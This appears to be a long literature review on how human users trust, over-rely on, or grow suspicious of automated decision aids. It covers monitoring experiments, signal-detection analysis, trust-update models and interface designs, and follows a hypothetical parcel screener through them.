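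The alternating automation was about 72% reliable on average, better than the constantly poor one, yet people caught more of its failures. This is hard to square with the calibration view, according to which people should trust the worse machine less and therefore watch it more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would catch more failures with the alternating automation. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form an impression of a device early on and stop reconsidering it if the device keeps behaving the same way. The result also fits Calhoun and colleagues' expectation that inconsistent technology arouses more suspicion than consistently bad technology. But the experimenters measured neither trust nor suspicion, so participants may just have learned from the changes that the meters were worth watching.

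The experiment cannot show whether the gain was in sensitivity, because the 1992 report gives the share of failures that people detected and how fast they responded, but not how often they pressed a key when nothing was wrong. People who pressed a key whenever they were in doubt would also have detected more failures, even if their sensitivity had not improved.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a larger study, reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. Over four half-hour sessions, people using automation with constant reliability again detected far fewer failures than people using automation whose reliability alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

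People with constant automation could therefore recognise a failed meter but had trouble dividing their attention. Their sensitivity could still improve, because a person busy with the fuel tanks doesn't see the meters, and looking at them more often gives better evidence. In the 1992 experiment, the alternating group did as well as the others at tracking and fuel management, so their better monitoring does not seem to have come from neglecting those tasks.

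*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) came closer to measuring sensitivity. It scored 30 participants, most of them training for a private pilot's licence, using *A′*, which counts false alarms as well as detections and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. Participants averaged 0.86 with alternating automation and 0.77 with constant automation.

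Of the monitoring results, this one is the most suggestive of better sensitivity, but it is not proof, because Prinzel's formula for *A′* is the average of *H* and 1 − *F*, which a shift in criterion can change. When Daniel became more ready to object, his *A′* rose from 0.74 to 0.87 although his *d′* stayed the same. Such a shift could account for the whole difference between Prinzel's two conditions. Separate figures for detections and false alarms would show whether it did, but Prinzel reports only the combined score.

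The difference came mainly from people who had little confidence in their own ability to monitor. With constant automation they scored significantly worse than they did with alternating automation, and worse than confident people did with either kind. The two groups had been equally good at spotting rare signals in an earlier test, so the less confident participants were probably leaving more of the job to the machine. Alternating automation may help such people by making the machine harder to rely on, but it seems to have done little for people who were already watching.

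Prinzel describes a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the meters to the centre of the screen. People still missed failures when the automation's reliability was constant.

### When failures are rare

Automation that misses one fault in eight is much worse than anything an airline would buy. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) used more realistic reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people could detect a single failure of the automation over three sessions.

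As the system's reliability increased, participants trusted it more and their monitoring became severely impaired. Monitoring also worsened as they gained experience with the system and when the displays were more mentally demanding. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation describing two closely similar studies, Bailey (2004) adds that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were poorer monitors overall.

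These results suggest that a less trusting user would have caught more failures. But people can miss more of a better machine's failures without becoming careless or any less able to recognise them.

Suppose Daniel returns to his original cut-off, where he flags half the errors. Because errors are rare, an item right at that cut-off has about a 23% chance of being wrong. The developer then improves the aid so that it makes only 4 errors in 1,000 items. An item that looks as odd as before is now less likely to be wrong, so if Daniel still wants a 23% chance of error before he objects, the item must look odder. With the same *d′* of 2.32, he will now flag only about a quarter of the errors. A manager who looked at his detection rate would think he had become complacent, although he is still applying the same standard.

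Some of the decline that Bailey and Scerbo found could therefore be a sensible shift in criterion. One failure per person is also far too few to estimate anyone's sensitivity, since each person either notices it or doesn't. The effect of demanding displays is easier to explain as a loss of sensitivity, because a display that is hard to interpret gives poorer evidence. The rarity of failures cannot fully explain poor monitoring, because in the 1992 experiment people with constant automation missed failures about equally often whether a block contained two or seven.

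Recording how people respond when nothing has gone wrong makes it easier to separate sensitivity from criterion. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* does this with data from 60 people who used decision aids that were initially 75% or 90% reliable. Reliability then fell by 0%, 5% or 10% without warning, and the analysis tracks how many users had reported a failure after 20 to 100 trials.

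When the drop in reliability was small, users of the 90% aid were less likely to report a failure than users of the 75% aid. As the drop grew, their reports increased more steeply. Their reluctance to report small drops suggests a stricter criterion, while the steeper increase is consistent with greater sensitivity. The change was also easier for them to spot, because a fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 75% to 65% raises it by only 40%. Users of an aid with a good record may therefore be slower to report a small decline but more likely to notice a large one.

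### Distrust and thinking of alternatives

Social psychology experiments do make people distrustful on purpose, though usually of other people. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) reported three such experiments in *Encoding under Trust and Distrust*, testing what comes to mind when people read a message while distrustful.

People normally recognise a word faster after reading one with a similar meaning, such as "transitory" after "temporary". After seeing something that aroused distrust, they instead recognised "transitory" faster when it followed its opposite, "permanent". This kind of effect appeared even when the distrust was unrelated to the message, and when people had no chance to prepare a response. Schul and colleagues concluded that distrust automatically leads people to consider what would follow if the information were false.

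In *The value of distrust*, Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2008) contrast distrust with trust, in which people take a message as true and think of routine ideas that agree with it. They propose that distrustful thinking may carry over into situations that look nothing like the one that aroused it.

Distrust might therefore help Daniel think of a smuggler in the first place. The mechanism doesn't require a human source, and since unrelated distrust was enough, a warning about one machine might change how a user thinks about another.

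But the experiments measured associations between words, and there were no errors to find. "Permanent" comes to mind whether or not "temporary" was the right word. A distrustful user of the screening aid would presumably think of alternatives for the 980 right answers as well as the 20 wrong ones. If thinking of an alternative leads Daniel to open the parcel, he gains evidence and his sensitivity may improve, but if it only makes every answer seem more doubtful, it shifts his criterion. The word experiments don't show which would happen.

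### What lie detection suggests

Research on lie detection comes closer to the question because participants usually watch people who are either lying or telling the truth and judge which they are doing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many such experiments and found that, on average, people correctly identified 47% of lies and wrongly called 39% of true statements lies.

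That is a *d′* of only about 0.2. With so little sensitivity, judges suspicious enough to catch two-thirds of the lies would also disbelieve about 59% of the true statements. They would catch more lies mainly because they disbelieved more statements overall.

People whose work makes them suspicious seem to show a similar pattern. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *"He's guilty!"*, used signal detection theory to review studies that compared police investigators, and people trained to spot deception, with untrained people. The investigators and trained people were more inclined to judge that someone was lying but no better at distinguishing lies from the truth. This is the clearest case of a shift in criterion without a gain in sensitivity, but it is not a pure test of suspicion, since police officers differ from students in many ways besides suspicion and training may teach people to look for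 the wrong signs.

Judges in these experiments usually have only the speaker to go on. They cannot check a claim against a witness or a receipt, so a suspicious judge can only believe less. Many users of automation have other sources to check. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a second receiver that showed the ship's true position, and suspicion would have given them a reason to read it properly. A machine may also repeat the same mistake, so a user who sees the outcomes can learn to recognize its errors.

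A user who sees only the aid's verdict and cannot open the parcel is much more like a judge in a lie-detection experiment. This user is worse off in that only 2% of the aid's answers are wrong, whereas typically about half the statements in the experiments are lies. A user who flagged answers at the rates Bond and DePaulo found would flag about 9 of the 20 errors and 382 of the 980 right answers.

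The lie-detection results therefore apply best when users have no independent evidence. They suggest that telling these users to be suspicious will mostly make them reject more good answers. When users can get such evidence, the effect of suspicion depends on whether it makes them look at it, and these experiments were not designed to test that.

### What suspicion costs

People who watch for rare signals for long periods report tiredness, restlessness and headaches, and their performance tends to decline as their mental resources run down. Suspicion adds the work of thinking up explanations and testing them. A user who stays suspicious all day may have less attention left for the item that needs it.

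Refusing to hand over work can also increase a user's workload and worsen performance. When the tasks in Prinzel's experiment became harder, participants could let the automation take over the tracking. Among those with less confidence in themselves, 87% did so, but none of the more confident participants did. The confident participants found the harder periods more demanding and, according to Prinzel, performed worse in them than those who had accepted help. They were not necessarily suspicious of the automation, but a user who kept the work out of suspicion would have the same workload.

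Acting on suspicion takes time, even when the other source is always right. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which people search an aerial image for a target. They can ask an automated assistant, whose arrow appears immediately and points to the target 70% of the time, or a human commander, whose arrow is always right but takes five seconds to appear. People who always wait for the commander spend five extra seconds on every search to avoid a wrong arrow on 30% of them. Waiting saves time only if a wrong arrow delays them by more than about 17 seconds.

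An attacker may even try to make an organisation's staff suspicious. Lebiere and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could disrupt a machine only occasionally might spread the attacks over a long period, so that the operator slowly comes to doubt it. If a few strange errors persuaded Daniel to sort everything by hand, the attacker would have stopped him from using an aid that still worked almost perfectly.

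Suspicion is especially harmful when it is directed at alarms. Lebiere and colleagues cite research on anaesthesia in which health workers thought many of the alarms were false and ignored them. They were sometimes right to, but their suspicion made them less likely to notice danger, and the habit can lead people to ignore a real emergency.

The effect of suspicion therefore depends on which outputs a user doubts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* draws on work by Joachim Meyer, who distinguished how people respond when an alarm sounds from how they behave while it is silent. A user who doubts that silence means safety looks for dangers the machine has missed, while one who doubts the alarm is slower to act on dangers it has found.

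In one week, the screening aid stops 26 items, 8 of them dangerous and 18 harmless, and passes 974, 2 of them dangerous. Daniel would find the most errors by doubting the items it stops, because 18 of its 20 errors are there. But if he releases all 26 without opening them, he corrects 18 errors and lets 8 dangerous items through. The number of errors falls from 20 to 10, but all 10 dangerous items have been released.

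## How users move between trust and suspicion over time

Daniel's suspicion can come and go. Suppose he starts the job expecting the aid to be good. After a few quiet weeks, he relies on it more and opens fewer parcels. Then it passes everything from a new supplier, and he begins to wonder why. If he finds a harmless explanation, he goes back to relying on the aid. If he finds a serious fault, or keeps seeing odd results that nobody can explain, he may settle into distrust.

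Researchers have observed parts of this cycle, but in separate experiments. They have recorded trust rising while a machine works well, falling when it fails and recovering afterwards. They have also made people suspicious and seen the suspicion fade. But the experiments that recorded trust after every answer did not track suspicion, and the main experiment on what causes suspicion did not measure trust in the machine. The steps from falling trust to suspicion, and from suspicion back to trust, are still mostly hypothetical.

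De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) propose one such model in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*. In what they call passive calibration, people predict how trustworthy a partner will be, weigh the risk of working with it, and revise the prediction when the partner surprises them. In active calibration, people know that trust is at issue and deliberately try to influence how it develops. Daniel would be calibrating passively during his quiet weeks, and actively when he opens parcels to find out how far he can trust the aid. The model does not specify how large a surprise it takes to move him from passive to active calibration.

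### How trust changes from one answer to the next

For *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, X. Jessie Yang and colleagues tested 75 people's memory for pictures. Participants studied 150 pictures and then saw 40 pairs, each with one picture from the set. From each pair, they picked the picture they remembered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and chose again. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After learning whether their final answer was correct, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

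| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation moved trust about three times as far as a right one. Errors deserve more weight, as they did with the good and poor aids earlier. One wrong answer should cancel out about four right ones when the task is to tell an aid that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. By that standard, participants gave errors somewhat too little weight.

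Trust fell further when a wrong recommendation led people to give up a right answer than when they ignored it (5.0 points against 3.7). Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. If Daniel catches an error before the parcel leaves the building, he may therefore lose less trust than he should, and he may not check more carefully afterwards. But the participants chose when to follow the aid, so they may have followed bad advice mainly when they already trusted the aid more and their trust had further to fall.

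In the *contrast effect*, people judge the aid against their own performance. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if the person had first chosen wrongly, but by only 1.2 if the person had been right without help. A wrong recommendation seemed to lower trust more when the person's first answer was right, though that difference was only marginally significant. Yang and colleagues also treat this as a bias, but it could be a reasonable inference. The pictures a person remembers are probably the easier ones, and an aid that fails on easy pictures is more worrying than one that fails on hard ones. The researchers had fixed how often the aid would be right, but participants didn't know that.

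Initial expectations also had a lasting effect. Before the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about how readily they trusted machines in general. Each additional ten points on the questionnaire was associated with about 4.5 more points of trust after the fortieth picture, after controlling for the aid's reliability. But questionnaire scores had no significant effect on how much trust changed after any single answer. More trusting people apparently started with higher trust and then responded to the aid much as everyone else did.

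### A rule for updating trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned such findings into a rule for predicting each person's next rating. The rule keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones, and predicts that

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Each success adds an amount *s* to *a*, and each failure adds an amount *f* to *b*. Ruth's estimate of the aid's reliability is a special case where both totals start at 1 and every answer adds 1. Guo and Yang let the two starting totals and the two amounts differ from person to person. As the totals grow, each new answer changes trust less, so trust settles with experience.

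It may not settle at the right level, though. With a machine of reliability *r*, trust approaches

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

If a user gives failures twice the weight of successes, her trust in a machine that is 90% reliable approaches 82%, and no amount of further experience will raise it to 90%. She can therefore undertrust the machine even when the loop between experience and trust works as it should.

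Guo and Yang tested the rule on ratings from 39 people who had each worked with simulated drones for 100 trials. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 for two earlier models. But it failed badly for some people, and four participants almost always reported very low trust. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. *Bayesian decision makers* changed their trust roughly as the rule predicted, *disbelievers* kept it low throughout, and *oscillators* gave ratings that swung widely. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) reported the same types in a different task.

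In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) report a larger experiment that shows how common each type is and how its members behave. The 130 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while a detector indicated whether drone photographs showed a threat. They could accept the detector's judgment or switch screens to check the photographs, which took time away from the circle. The detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time. After each of the 100 trials, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust.

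| | Users | Starting trust | Change after a success | Change after a failure | Trials in which they looked for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 (70%) | 64% | +0.22 | −0.33 | 51% |
| Disbelievers | 25 (19%) | 18% | +0.09 | −0.28 | 78% |
| Oscillators | 14 (11%) | 52% | +0.26 | −0.50 | 54% |

The starting levels and changes, in percentage points, come from putting each group's average fitted values into the rule, so they do not describe any particular person. They do show that the disbelievers started with little trust in the detector, rather than losing it through a bad experience. Before the experiment, they had also expected less from automation than the others had, so their low trust does not seem to have been the end of a cycle.

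Their trust could still change under the rule, but the detector was poor and gave them little reason to change. If the same average values applied to the screening aid, which is right 98% of the time, a disbeliever's trust would rise from 18% to about 51% over one week's 1,000 items. But she would have to learn how every item turned out, and a user who sorts by hand usually doesn't.

Although the disbelievers checked more, their detection scores were not significantly better than those of the other groups, and they did worse than the Bayesian decision makers at keeping the circle on target. Their total score averaged 963 out of 1,500, compared with 1,082 for the Bayesian decision makers.

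Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from seven traits, such as neuroticism and extraversion. Their decision tree correctly classified 70% of the people they tested it on. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been about as accurate, since 70% of all participants were of that type, but it would have misclassified every disbeliever and oscillator.

### Do oscillators change mode?

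An oscillator might be alternating between relying on the machine and suspecting it. She might also have a single estimate of the machine's reliability that changes abruptly, or be using the rating scale carelessly.

Researchers identify oscillators by how badly the rule predicts their trust ratings, which does not separate these possibilities. Suppose the rule predicts a steady 65% for two users. One rates her trust at 90% for the first 50 trials and 40% for the last 50, as if something had made her suspicious halfway through. The other alternates between 90% and 40% from one trial to the next. Both users' ratings are always 25 points from the prediction, so they get the same error score, close to the average of 24 points that Chung and Yang found for oscillators.

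The fitted values suggest that the detector's successes and failures did not cause the swings, since a typical oscillator's trust should have moved by half a point or less after each answer. But the rule cannot represent someone who forgets old answers and reacts mostly to the latest one. That person's ratings would count as noise under the rule, even though they would be a clear example of a volatile estimate.

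People's behavior is more informative than their ratings. If oscillators changed mode, they should have checked nearly every photograph for long stretches, then accepted the detector's verdict for long stretches. Chung and Yang report only how often each group checked overall. Oscillators checked on 54% of trials, about the same as Bayesian decision makers, but the average would be the same whether someone checked the first 54 of 100 trials or 54 at random.

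Nothing else about the oscillators suggests suspicion. They scored higher on positive mood than the other groups and expected more of automation than the disbelievers did. There were only 14 oscillators and the study did not measure suspicion, so volatile estimates or erratic use of the scale are at least as plausible as a switch between trust and suspicion.

A discrete change in behaviour could still come from a smoothly changing estimate. de Visser and colleagues define trust as the process of setting and updating a "discrete interaction policy". On this definition, Daniel's opinion of the aid might slip by a point a day for a month without visible effect, until one morning he starts opening every parcel. To show that he had become suspicious, rather than just crossed a threshold, researchers would need evidence that he had also begun to consider explanations he had not considered before.

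### What makes a user suspicious

Calhoun and colleagues describe a convoy experiment that tested whether erratic advice, a trusting nature or a heavy workload would affect suspicion. In each round, the 261 students chose one of three routes through a city. They had a map of earlier roadside bombs and recent hostile activity, along with figures for traffic, distance, fuel and road quality. An automated adviser also recommended a route. After choosing, the students learned whether their route was the best, a pass or a fail. They all knew that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser.

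Some students had an adviser that always recommended the best route, and others had one that always recommended the worst. For the rest, the adviser recommended the best, middling and worst routes twice each over six test rounds. To increase the workload, the experimenters made some students calculate fuel needs by hand, choose within 15 seconds, or do both.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Inconsistent advice arouses more suspicion than consistently good or bad advice | Not supported: consistently bad advice aroused the most |
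| 2. More trusting people are less suspicious | Generally supported, but the link was weak |
| 3. Busier people are less suspicious | Partly supported |
| 4. Busier people differ less from one another in suspicion | Not supported |
| 5. The adviser's consistency matters less to busier people | Not supported |
| 6. A trusting nature matters less to busier people | Not supported |

Suspicion rose as the advice got worse. The adviser's quality accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall suspicion and 11% of the variation in perceived harmful intent. Calhoun and colleagues conclude that a machine's performance may matter more than its consistency. A fall in trust alone could produce the same pattern, so the result does not distinguish suspicion from low trust.

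This was a weak test of inconsistency, however. Each student rated suspicion only once, because the researchers worried that repeated questions would make people suspicious. One group gave its ratings after the first test round, another after the third, and another after the last, with a third of the students in each group. Students who had seen only one test round could hardly tell an inconsistent adviser from a consistently bad one. The researchers combined the three groups for simplicity, so the analysis does not show whether inconsistency began to matter once students had seen more of it.

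Workload had a narrower effect than the third prediction suggests. Busier students reported less general suspicion and spent less time thinking about what the adviser might be up to, but they were not significantly less uncertain or less inclined to perceive harmful intent. So a busy user may keep feeling that something is wrong without doing anything about it. If Daniel has 1,000 items to get through, warning him about smugglers may leave him worried but no more likely to work out how they are beating the aid.

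The last three predictions depended on the assumption that suspicion takes a lot of mental effort, so a heavy enough workload would prevent it. They may have failed because suspicion takes less effort than Bobko and colleagues supposed. Or the workload may have been too light, since students could neglect the fuel calculation and think about the route instead.

Other people can arouse suspicion too. Calhoun and colleagues summarise a small experiment in which participants watched videos of students who might have cheated, then discussed what they had seen. Participants were more suspicious after the discussion, particularly if their group included an actor who voiced suspicion. The experiment tested suspicion of a person rather than a machine, but a worried colleague could plausibly make Daniel suspicious of the aid, just as gossip changed how people responded to alarms.

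What people learn about one machine can also affect how they treat another. de Visser and colleagues report an experiment in which participants supervised four drones with target-recognition software and could look at an image before accepting the software's result. Participants who learned that one drone was right only 70% of the time checked the other three more often than participants who knew that all four were perfect. They also trusted those three less, although none of them ever made a mistake.

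This seems to conflict with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust did not spread to an independent component. But four similar drones probably have more in common than a pump and a heater, so a fault in one is better evidence about the others. Participants still checked the faulty drone most. People who had no information about the drones' performance generally checked more than those who had it, so news of a fault seems to have prevented complacency about the other three drones rather than created new suspicion.

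### How long suspicion lasts

Suspicion, as Bobko and colleagues define it, ends when the user finds out what is going on. Khazon proposed that suspicion can also end because it takes too much mental effort to keep up for long, and that it fades as people lose the ability or motivation to continue. Khazon tested this explanation in a dissertation study, which Calhoun and colleagues summarise.

The study collected data from 370 people, using a version of the suspicion scale and a thought-listing task. In the preliminary findings, suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. Khazon's explanation predicts the fall, which deserves more confidence than the exact shape of the curve. The initial rise might even come from the questions, since tracking suspicion over time means asking about it repeatedly, which the convoy researchers took care to avoid.

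Suspicion may fall because people have found an explanation or seen nothing more to worry about, so a fall doesn't show that they got tired. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is tampering with the aid. If someone is, each day's inspection has a 30% chance of revealing it. After five days without finding anything, he should put the chance of tampering at about 14%, even if he is as alert and willing to inspect as he was at the start.

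These explanations predict different changes in the parts of suspicion. A tired user should think less about the problem but remain just as uncertain, while a user who has found an answer should both think less and be less uncertain. Something like the first pattern appeared in the convoy experiment, where workload reduced thinking without significantly reducing uncertainty. But the experiment compared busy students with less busy ones, not the same people before and after they grew tired. A better test would be to give people a break. Suspicion that faded through fatigue should return after rest if its original cause is still there, whereas rest should make no difference to people who have resolved their doubts.

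The difference matters to Daniel's manager. If Daniel stopped doubting the aid because he investigated his doubts, he can safely rely on it again. If he just ran out of energy, he may go back to relying on it while the smuggler is still at work, and his behaviour will look the same in both cases.

Some people may also stay suspicious after the cause has gone. Bobko, Bratt and Hirshfield designed an experiment to test this, in which participants would search the web while the screen flashed and pages loaded slowly or contained stilted English. They might also hear screams from a nearby corridor. The researchers predicted that, once the disturbances stopped, people who were more intelligent, creative, neurotic or generally prone to suspicion would stay suspicious for longer. If this prediction is right, some users could take much longer than others to rely on a machine again after the same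 event.

### Recovery after a failure

Trust falls quickly after a failure and usually comes back slowly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust had been rising gently while the pump worked, and it dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Part of each loss therefore carried over into later trials, even when the pump was working again.

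In a 2012 study, Manzey and colleagues found a similar drop in trust when one or two failures interrupted a run of about 20 successes. They described two feedback loops, one in which successes build trust and a stronger one in which failures reduce it. In this account, trust recovers through the same slow growth as before, starting from a lower level.

Trust falls and recovers in a similar way in driving simulators. Drivers' trust in a highly automated car tends to grow while the car drives without trouble, dip after a malfunction, and return as trouble-free driving continues. Trust can also dip when the car reaches a design limit and asks the driver to take over, even though it is working correctly. But trust may not dip at all if drivers have learned beforehand why malfunctions happen and how the car will respond.

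An update rule can explain that last result if the information changes how drivers interpret a malfunction. A driver who expects a perfect car takes a malfunction as strong evidence that the car is worse than she thought. A driver who knows that malfunctions happen occasionally and end in a safe stop may trust the car less at first, but she has less reason to lower her trust after one because it is roughly what she expected.

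A simulated malfunction cannot injure anyone, however, so drivers may forgive it more easily than a real one. A recovered trust rating also does not prove that the driver has gone back to her old habits. She may trust the car as much as she did before the failure but still glance at the road more often.

### Why reliance lags behind trust

A user can also regain trust in a machine but continue to work by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators used automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. But operators also tend to stay with whichever method they are already using, which is known as inertia, so Daniel may not switch every time one overtakes the other.

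Gao and Lee's 2006 model of reliance allows for inertia by carrying part of an operator's previous preference over into the next decision. In a simplified example, Daniel's preference is positive when he favours the aid and negative when he favours sorting by hand. At each decision, it moves a fifth of the way towards his trust minus his self-confidence. His trust is 90 and his self-confidence is 80, so his preference has settled at +10.

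Then an error reduces his trust to 60, which makes the difference −20. His preference drops to +4 and then to −0.8, so he uses the aid once more before switching to sorting by hand. If he keeps working by hand, his preference eventually settles at −20. If a colleague's good results then restore his trust to 90, his preference rises to −14, −9.2, −5.4 and −2.3 before it becomes positive. He sorts by hand four more times even though he already trusts the aid more than himself.

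Returning to the aid takes him longer than leaving it did because his preference for manual work had time to grow strong. Ruth's and Daniel's different thresholds for relying on an aid would also delay a switch, but a user can defend a threshold as a standard of proof, while inertia may be only habit. Inertia can still be useful when switching takes time or risks a mistake, because it keeps the user from changing methods after every answer.

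The contrast effect could make the initial switch faster. When the aid gets an item wrong that Daniel got right, he loses trust in the aid and may also gain confidence in himself. Both changes shift the difference between his trust and his self-confidence in the same direction. For this reason, Yang and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat trust and self-confidence as independent.

To an observer, inertia looks a lot like lingering suspicion. A manager who sees Daniel sorting by hand a week after the developer repaired the aid may assume that he still suspects it. The manager could find out by leaving the aid running beside him and seeing whether he looks at its answers. If he is suspicious, he has a reason to compare them with his own. If he is only used to working by hand, he may never look, and asking him to use the aid for a morning may do more than explaining the repair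 again.

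## Designs that help users know when to rely and when to check

Besides talking to Daniel about the aid, his manager can change what its screen shows, what he practises on before he starts, or whether he gives his own answer before he sees the aid's. Some designs give users reasons to trust a machine or to withhold trust, some prompt them to look for faults, and some warn them when they seem to be relying on it at the wrong time.

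A design that makes users accept fewer wrong answers may have improved their sensitivity (how well they tell right answers from wrong ones) or only shifted their criterion (how readily they accept any answer), so a good test also counts how many right answers they accept. Some studies count neither the right nor the wrong answers that users accept. For example, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did not measure how well the system performed, so it asked users to judge whether their trust matched what the system could do. Users could be confident that their trust was well matched and still accept every wrong answer.

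### Stating how reliable the machine is

The most direct design is to tell users the machine's record. Mehrotra and colleagues describe two early tests. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke found that giving people information about an expert system helped them judge how reliable it was, but had little effect on whether they took its advice. In 2008, Wang and colleagues studied an aid that helps soldiers tell friend from enemy. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted and relied on it more than people who did not.

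In the first test, the information changed people's beliefs but hardly changed their behavior. In the second, better-informed people relied on the aid more. Neither result shows that people got better at spotting wrong answers, and a single overall figure was unlikely to help them do that.

A record for each type of case is more useful. If the screen showed Ruth that the aid gets 70% of "items like this one" right, she would know where to spend her time, and Masalonis's air traffic training suggests that people can use such knowledge. But somebody has to choose the types and collect enough results for each. The aid also has to assign each item to the right type, and it may well misclassify the strangest ones.

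Confidence displays give a figure for the system's confidence in each answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested one in an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. When the AI was unsure of a suggestion, some participants saw a line stating its confidence. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw the same suggestions and explanations without the line.

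A confidence display also gives no warning when the machine is wrong but highly confident. If the aid can't distinguish a smuggler's coffee tins from ordinary groceries, it will pass them with high confidence, and the display will reassure Daniel when he should be worried.

### Showing people the machine's limits

Designers can also explain in advance what a machine is bad at. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, participants saw a picture of a skin lesion, the AI's score for how likely it was to be melanoma, and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They also saw a reliability score, which showed how closely the case resembled those the AI had learned from. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy,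 and the best estimators could earn a small bonus.

Before the cases, each group received a different introduction to the AI. One group saw no examples. Others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer, even though the lesion was the same.

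Only this last introduction had a reliable effect, and only on people's judgements of individual cases. The groups' scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ once the analysis controlled for factors such as how trusting people had been beforehand. Whether the examples were flattering or unflattering made no difference. There was also no sign that people's judgements became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

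Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The AI did better on some of the five sets of cases than on others. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's case ratings were from the AI's actual performance, and the introduction for about 3%.

Some of that difference may come from how the gap is calculated. A participant who always rates her trust at 70% is off by 10 points on a set where the AI is right 80% of the time, and by 20 points on a set where it is right 50% of the time. Her error depends on the set even though her trust does not. This effect can be large. On the general trust questionnaire, the set of cases accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in people's scores, but for 12% of the variation in the gap between those scores and the AI's performance. For the case ratings themselves, the set accounted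 for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

The participants rated predictions but never had to accept or reject one, so it is still unknown whether the warning about distorted pictures would help anyone catch a missed melanoma. The warning describes the AI as fragile without identifying which of its answers are wrong.

### Explanations and the cost of using them

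An explanation of a single answer could help users decide whether to rely on that answer, which a general warning cannot do, because it gives them something to check. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations also persuaded people to accept bad recommendations. It also cites a set of five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

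The costs view predicts this. If the screening aid outlines the object that made it stop a parcel, Ruth can see at a glance whether it is a knife or an umbrella. If it lists the ten features that most influenced its decision, she would have to think about each one, which could be as much work as opening the parcel. She will probably do neither, and the list may still make her think the aid is competent.

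According to *AI Watchdog*, people who saw part of an AI's solution to a problem relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the complete solution relied on them even less. A complete solution gives the user more to verify. Software that broke a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions also made it easier for users to verify the output and correct the analysis.

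An explanation that makes answers easier to check should help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because people who look at the evidence can confirm correct answers as well as catch errors. If nobody checks the explanation, it can only make users rely on the system more or less, regardless of whether its answers are right.

### What rail signallers understand

Users can also come to understand a machine over years of working with it. On parts of the British railway, a system called Automated Route Setting sets train routes using the timetable and its own rules about which late train should go first. Signallers supervise it and can switch it off, but they usually leave it running and step in when they want a different decision.

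Researchers watched 21 experienced signallers in four control centres, usually for 90 minutes each, and recorded what each was doing every five seconds. Afterwards the signallers rated the automation on 19 statements. Those who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and they also trusted it more. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was.

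Muir and Moray found that competence was the main influence on trust. The results for the signallers may have differed because the signallers largely agreed about the system's competence, so their opinions of it could not explain why some intervened more than others. All of them thought the system performed well in normal running, and many thought it did badly when trains were disrupted.

The signallers spent between 16% and 73% of their time monitoring, even though conditions at each workstation were similar across visits. Those who monitored more and those who monitored less gave similar answers to every question about trust. This is some evidence against the idea that people watch a machine because they trust it less, but the comparison involved only 14 people.

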